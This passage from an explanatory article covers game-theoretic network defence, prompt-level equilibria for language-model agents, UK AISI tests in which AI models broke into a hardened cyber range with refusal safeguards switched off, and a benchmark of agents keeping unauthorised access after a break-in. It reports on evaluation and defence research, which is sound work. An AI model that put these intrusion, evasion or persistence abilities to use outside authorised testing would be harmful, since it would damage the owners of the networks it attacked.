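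$$P_\pi(c \mid \theta, \lambda) = \frac{f(d(\theta,c);\lambda)}{\sum_{x \in \pi} f(d(\theta,x);\lambda)}$$

Here *d* is the number of steps between two nodes, and *f* is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of random events in a fixed time. The denominator makes the probabilities along the path add up to 1.

The defender doesn't know the attacker's path or starting point. It therefore chooses the probability *σ*(*c*) of inspecting each node so as to minimise the attacker's best chance of escaping:

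$$\min_{\sigma} \; \max_{\pi,\,\theta} \Big[\, 1 - \sum_c \sigma(c)\, P_\pi(c \mid \theta, \lambda) \Big]$$

This is the same calculation as in the guard game, except that the attacker is moving. Suppose the attacker starts at a known entry point and can take one of two routes to the target. The short route passes through machine A, and the long one passes through B and then C. The defender can inspect A, B or C. With *λ* = 2, the value used in the paper's experiments, the model gives these probabilities.

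| Route | Still at the entry point | First machine | Second machine | At the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 40% (A) | – | 40% |
| Long | 16% | 32% (B) | 32% (C) | 21% |

If the defender always inspects A, the attacker avoids it by taking the long route. If the defender instead inspects A with probability *p* and B otherwise, the chance of catching the attacker is 0.40*p* on the short route and 0.32(1 − *p*) on the long one. These are equal when *p* is about 0.44, so the defender should inspect A 44% of the time and B 56%. It then catches the attacker in about 18% of inspections, whichever route the attacker takes.

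Experts normally draw the graph by hand. In the new system, a language model draws it from the records of what an agent has done so far. The graphs had 6 to 15 nodes, 70% to 90% of which matched nodes that experts had identified. The system has no reliable probabilities for each step, so it estimates difficulty from the effort the agent spent, including the length and cost of its work. About every 80 actions, it computes an equilibrium and adds a short summary to the agent's instructions.

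In 44 runs on a cyber range with one well-known flaw, the attacker's success rate rose from 20.0% to 42.9% when the summary was added, and the cost per success fell from $0.32 to $0.12. With so few runs, the difference in success rate could be due to chance.

The system was also tested in attack-and-defence contests, where the most successful team had its attacking and defending agents share one graph for guidance. In one exercise, it won 52% of matches and lost 29% against a team with no such guidance. In another, it won 55% and lost 15% against a team whose two agents had separate guidance. Both teams in the second exercise could use equilibrium calculations, so the advantage probably came from sharing information.

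Sharing helps because the two machines in such a contest have the same flaws, so the defending agent can repair the flaws that the attacking agent finds in the opponent's machine. A company defending its own network has no identical opponent to learn from. The summary could also help by reminding an agent of what it has already tried, even if the equilibrium is inaccurate.

The equilibrium protects the defender only against attacks along routes in the graph. If the language model misses a route, the defender never inspects it, and an attacker who finds it can't be caught there. The patrol planners had a similar problem with wrong payoffs, but they usually had a complete list of targets, while a network defender may not know every route into the network.

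### An equilibrium over prompts

A different proposal treats the instructions given to a language model as the strategy. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, develops games in which each player chooses a *prompt*, the text that tells a model how to approach a decision. The model then turns the prompt into actions. The players are in equilibrium if none of them can do better by changing its own prompt while the others keep theirs. If prompt *p*ᵢ leads player *i*'s model to follow strategy *σ*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ), the condition for every alternative prompt *p*ᵢ is

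$$u_i\big(\sigma_i(p_i^*),\, \sigma_{-i}(p_{-i}^*)\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(\sigma_i(p_i),\, \sigma_{-i}(p_{-i}^*)\big)$$

where the stars mark the equilibrium prompts and −*i* stands for the other players.

This differs from an ordinary Nash equilibrium because a player can use only the strategies that its model produces in response to some prompt. Suppose the defender in the guard game has two prompts. Its model guards the first target 50% of the time with one prompt and 70% of the time with the other. The attacker also has two prompts. Its model always attacks the first target with one and always attacks the second target with the other.

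The defender's best choice is the 70% prompt, and the attacker's is to attack the first target, which earns 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Neither gains by switching prompts, so this is an equilibrium over prompts. But the defender is still exploitable, because the best mixed strategy, which guards the first target 80% of the time, would limit the loss to 0.8. If a new prompt produced that strategy, the defender would switch to it and the current equilibrium would no longer hold.

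The idea suits language-model agents because their operators can rewrite a prompt much more easily than they can control every action. But the number of possible prompts is unlimited, so nobody can check them all. An equilibrium among ten prompts does not cover an attacker who writes an eleventh, and it may no longer hold when either side changes its model.

Zhu presents the idea as theory, and none of the network contests described here tested it. Researchers could test it by finding an equilibrium among a set of prompts, freezing the defender's choice and having other people search for prompts that beat it. Similar tests exposed weaknesses in the Go programs.

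### The UK's hardest range

Some of the most capable attackers have so far faced networks without an active defender. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, earlier relied on adapted public hacking puzzles, which *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes as too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems. AISI has since built several custom ranges for testing new models, with defensive tools and more realistic layouts.

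In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls. Its designers considered likely threats, had the design reviewed for security and did not deliberately leave a way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). An attacker therefore had to find weaknesses that the designers didn't know about.

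On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy without human help. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

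Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence than the single sessions in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of winning all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the same network also shows that the newer models had become better attackers.

The test conditions helped the models in three ways. The institute turned off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse such work. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. An error in setting up the range gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. So the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with the public version, or how the models would fare against people or agents trying to stop them.

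Like the frozen Go programs, Zero Energy could not adapt to the attacker. The models had not spent months training against it, as the Go adversaries had against KataGo, but they found a way in within hours on a network they had never seen. A defender who relied only on fixed protections would be in serious trouble against such an attacker.

The results from the defended ranges don't show how much an active defender would have helped, because their attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, was much weaker and the effect of adding a defender ranged from nothing to complete prevention. Irregular's evasion tests offer some hope, since GPT-6 Astra failed about half of them and a defender who notices an attack has a chance to stop it. But the defender would also have to respond correctly within a few hours, and on the company network both defenders noticed the attacker and still lost.

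Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict the institute's result, because the tests used different systems, and the same model can break into one well-protected system but not another. Without waiting for a test with active defenders, the National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

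### Built-in security controls

Fixed protections can still make an attacker's job much harder. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents after a break-in. Each agent started with limited access to a machine and had to set up a way to keep that access after disruptions such as a restart or the loss of its original password. The agent's task is the intruder's side of FlipIt, where the defender can take back control at any time.

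The agents had three attempts at each of 203 tasks, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. An attempt failed if it damaged the machine's normal services. The researchers also ran 128 of the tasks with built-in security controls switched on, such as checks that block software without an approved digital signature.

| | Tasks | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks | 203 | 27.6% to 44.8% |
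| Tasks with security controls on | 128 | 5.5% to 13.3% |

The drop suggests that the controls worked even without a defender operating them. But the two rows don't cover the same tasks, since Chen and colleagues left out tasks that have no standard control, and some of the difference may come from that choice. The controls also did not stop the agents completely, and keeping access to one machine in ten may be enough for an intruder.

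GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate on the core tasks, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which both Astra models solved. These figures therefore probably understate what the newest models can do.
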